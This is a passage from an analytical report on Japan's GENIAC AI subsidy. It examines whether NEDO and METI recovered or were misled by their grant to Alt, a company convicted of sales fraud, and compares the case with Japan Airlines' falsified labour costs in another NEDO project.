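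The most authoritative remark came from the judge who convicted two of Alt's executives in May 2026. Jiji Press reported that he thought Alt should never have been listed. He was describing what Alt had achieved through false sales, and his remark did not cover the subsidy.

The imbalance arose because shareholders could see their losses, while taxpayers still cannot see theirs. By 楊's account, the shares fell from around 600 yen to less than 100. Alt published the cost of its computing but not the size of its grant, and nobody appears to have published what NEDO paid.

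### What METI and NEDO did about the award

The searches found no public notice that NEDO had cancelled Alt's grant, demanded repayment, filed a claim in the insolvency or barred the company from later rounds. They also found no statement that NEDO had decided against these steps.

Alt did not come up in the published excerpt of the METI minister's press conference on 15 July 2025, although it was an obvious occasion for a comment. The minister, Muto, opened by announcing 24 projects for GENIAC's third cycle. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Muto (Excerpt)* (2025), he promised support so that the models would quickly reach practical use. Reporters then asked him about electricity supply, the chipmaker Rapidus and car tariffs, but not about Alt, so he was not evading a question. The press had been reporting doubts about Alt's sales since April, but the third-party committee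 did not publish its findings until 13 days after the press conference.

The lack of a notice is compatible with several outcomes. NEDO may have paid Alt nothing and so had nothing to recover. It may have paid and then reclaimed the money privately. Or it may have paid for GPU time that Alt actually used and concluded it had no grounds to reclaim the money.

The timing makes the first possibility more plausible. Japanese agencies usually settle a subsidy after checking the costs of the finished project. The second cycle ended in April 2025, the same month as the market watchdog's searches, so NEDO's officials may have been checking Alt's invoices when the news broke and could have withheld whatever was still owed. This is an inference from normal practice and does not rule out payments during the project.

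The insolvency also leaves unclear whether NEDO made a claim. 楊 does not say who Alt's creditors are, so NEDO's absence from the article is almost no evidence either way. The creditor list in the court file would be much better evidence.

Barring Alt from later rounds would have had little effect by the time NEDO opened its next call in January 2026, because the company was heading for liquidation and could not have shown that it could fund its own share of the costs. A ban on individual researchers could still have mattered, since they can move to another applicant, but nothing in the criminal case suggests that Alt's engineers took part in the fraud.

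GENIAC continued, and NEDO runs a separate contest, GENIAC-PRIZE, which awards prize money. In its terms for the 2026 contest, NEDO reserves the right to cancel an award if the winner's application contained anything false, and says it will then demand the prize money back. Unlike the January 2026 rules for the computing subsidy, these terms do not require showing that the falsehood harmed the project. They show that NEDO is willing to write a simpler rule, although they never applied to Alt and nothing links them to its case.

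### The Japan Airlines case

A more ordinary subsidy fraud took place in another NEDO project, where Japan Airlines falsified its labour costs for work on drones and flying cars, according to Jiji Press' *JAL Fraudulently Receives Subsidies for State Project* (2026). In 2025 the airline told employees to record their working hours according to the plan it had given NEDO before the project started, apparently to receive the full original budget. If the plan allowed for 1,000 hours and staff worked 700, for example, NEDO would pay for 300 hours that nobody had worked.

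The matter came to light in January 2026, and an outside lawyer investigated. The airline plans to return about 280 million yen and will withdraw from NEDO's commissioned projects for the fiscal year, but it will continue its own work on flying cars.

Japan Airlines lied about the costs that NEDO was paying for, whereas Alt's proven deception was about its sales, and its cloud bills could still have been genuine. The airline's method would not have worked in Alt's round of GENIAC, because wages were not an eligible cost. The nearest equivalent would have been an inflated invoice for data preparation, which prosecutors have not alleged.

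The difference also affects how much money NEDO should get back. With false timesheets, an investigator can subtract the hours people worked from the hours the company claimed. No similar calculation exists for a company that spent its subsidy properly but might never have won it with honest accounts. NEDO would have to justify taking back either all of the subsidy or only part of it.

The airline's repayment does not prove that NEDO would have announced something similar about Alt. Jiji attributed the story to the airline and other sources, not to a NEDO notice, and reporters are more likely to look into a famous company than a bankrupt software firm's grant. The misconduct may also go back to 2022, so false timesheets could have gone unnoticed for more than three years at a company whose finances nobody had reason to doubt.

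### Did the award make Alt look trustworthy?

The obvious criticism of METI and NEDO is that the state endorsed a company whose sales were mostly fabricated. A search found no named critic making this argument, so what follows is analysis.

The dates look bad for the government, which announced Alt's selection the day before the company's shares began trading. A private investor who saw news of the selection and the listing together could reasonably have concluded that officials had examined the company and judged it favorably.

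However, the announcement came too late to cause some of the harm. Investors in a Japanese share offering normally must commit several days before trading begins, so most buyers of Alt's new shares would have done so without knowing the result. The exchange must also have approved the listing before the announcement. The award could still have influenced people who bought shares once trading began, as well as lenders or customers. Alt publicized it in a press release and named GENIAC in its annual report the following March, but there is no evidence of how many of these people gave the award any weight.

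The charge also depends on what people thought selection meant. The published criteria mainly covered the proposed model and the team, and METI's selection of a company did not certify that its accounts were true. This is clear from the call for applications, but much less clear from a headline about a startup winning government backing.

### Could NEDO rely on everyone else?

A defender of NEDO could reply that a subsidy agency is not an auditor and has to start from accounts that professionals have already checked. In Alt's case, the auditor, underwriter, exchange and venture investors all missed the fraud, though several of them had more money at stake than NEDO, or more time than the few weeks in which NEDO and METI chose an entire round of projects. No official seems to have made this argument publicly, so it too is analysis.

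This reply is good as far as it goes, but it assumes that each of these outsiders reached an independent view, when at least some of them were influenced by each other. *オルツ､一獲千金のIPOで目が曇り不正を見逃したプロたちの"実力"* (倉沢, 2026) includes an account of this from an unnamed person at a venture capital firm. Alt's founder, Yonekura, asked the firm for money in 2021. The investor remembered hearing stories of unpaid bills and bullying at Yonekura's previous company, but agreed to meet him because large funds had already invested in Alt and its valuation was high. Something about the meeting then felt wrong. This is one anonymous recollection, told after the scandal, and hindsight may have sharpened it. Still, it shows how one fund's investment could persuade another to set its doubts aside, even if the first fund had not examined Alt carefully.

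GENIAC's reviewers could have fallen into the same habit. Alt filed for its share offering while they were still judging the applications, so they could have known that a listing was close and trusted the company more because of it. The published record does not show whether they did.

A bigger problem for the defence is that, according to prosecutors, an audit firm had pointed to possible circular trading at Alt. The fraud was evidently visible enough for a professional to suspect it. However, the warning does not show that anyone at NEDO knew. If the firm told only Alt's managers, NEDO would have learned of it only by asking. If the firm also told the next auditor or the underwriter, it would be wrong to say that "everyone missed it", because people NEDO was relying on had a reason to doubt Alt and let the company through anyway.

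Officials who asked Alt about the transactions might have received a confident answer. Hioki, the former finance chief, joined in October 2021 and learned of the transactions that autumn. He testified that Yonekura called them a "groundbreaking scheme" and told him that experts had confirmed there was no problem, as 倉沢 reported in *｢容疑者Xでお願いします｣* (2026). Hioki has admitted the charges but was trying to play down his own part, so his account needs caution. If it is true, Alt's management could easily have given officials the same assurance, and they would have needed to ask which experts and contact them.

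The Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants announced on 2 September 2026 that it had suspended the membership rights of Shido, the auditor that signed Alt's accounts, for three months. It gave seven-month suspensions to two partners who had signed Alt's audit reports and asked the Financial Services Agency, the national regulator, to discipline them as well. These penalties make it hard to argue that Shido's signature gave much assurance about the accounts. But they came nearly two years after Alt's selection in 2024, so NEDO could not have known about them at the time.

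The institute had not spotted the problem either. 小島 reported that an earlier inspection of Shido had found no important deficiencies, and two days after announcing the penalties, the institute's president admitted that it had seen no problem with the firm's audit quality. An official checking Shido's reputation in 2024 would probably have heard nothing alarming. 楊 relays a report that the firm had handled few listings, which might have prompted questions, although many honest startups use small auditors.

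NEDO's paperwork also shows less reliance on auditors than the defence implies. The calls before and after Alt's did not list an auditor's report among the required documents, though an agency that meant to depend on an auditor's opinion would normally want to see it. The omission probably made no difference in Alt's case, because Shido had missed the fraud and its report would have reassured the reviewers.
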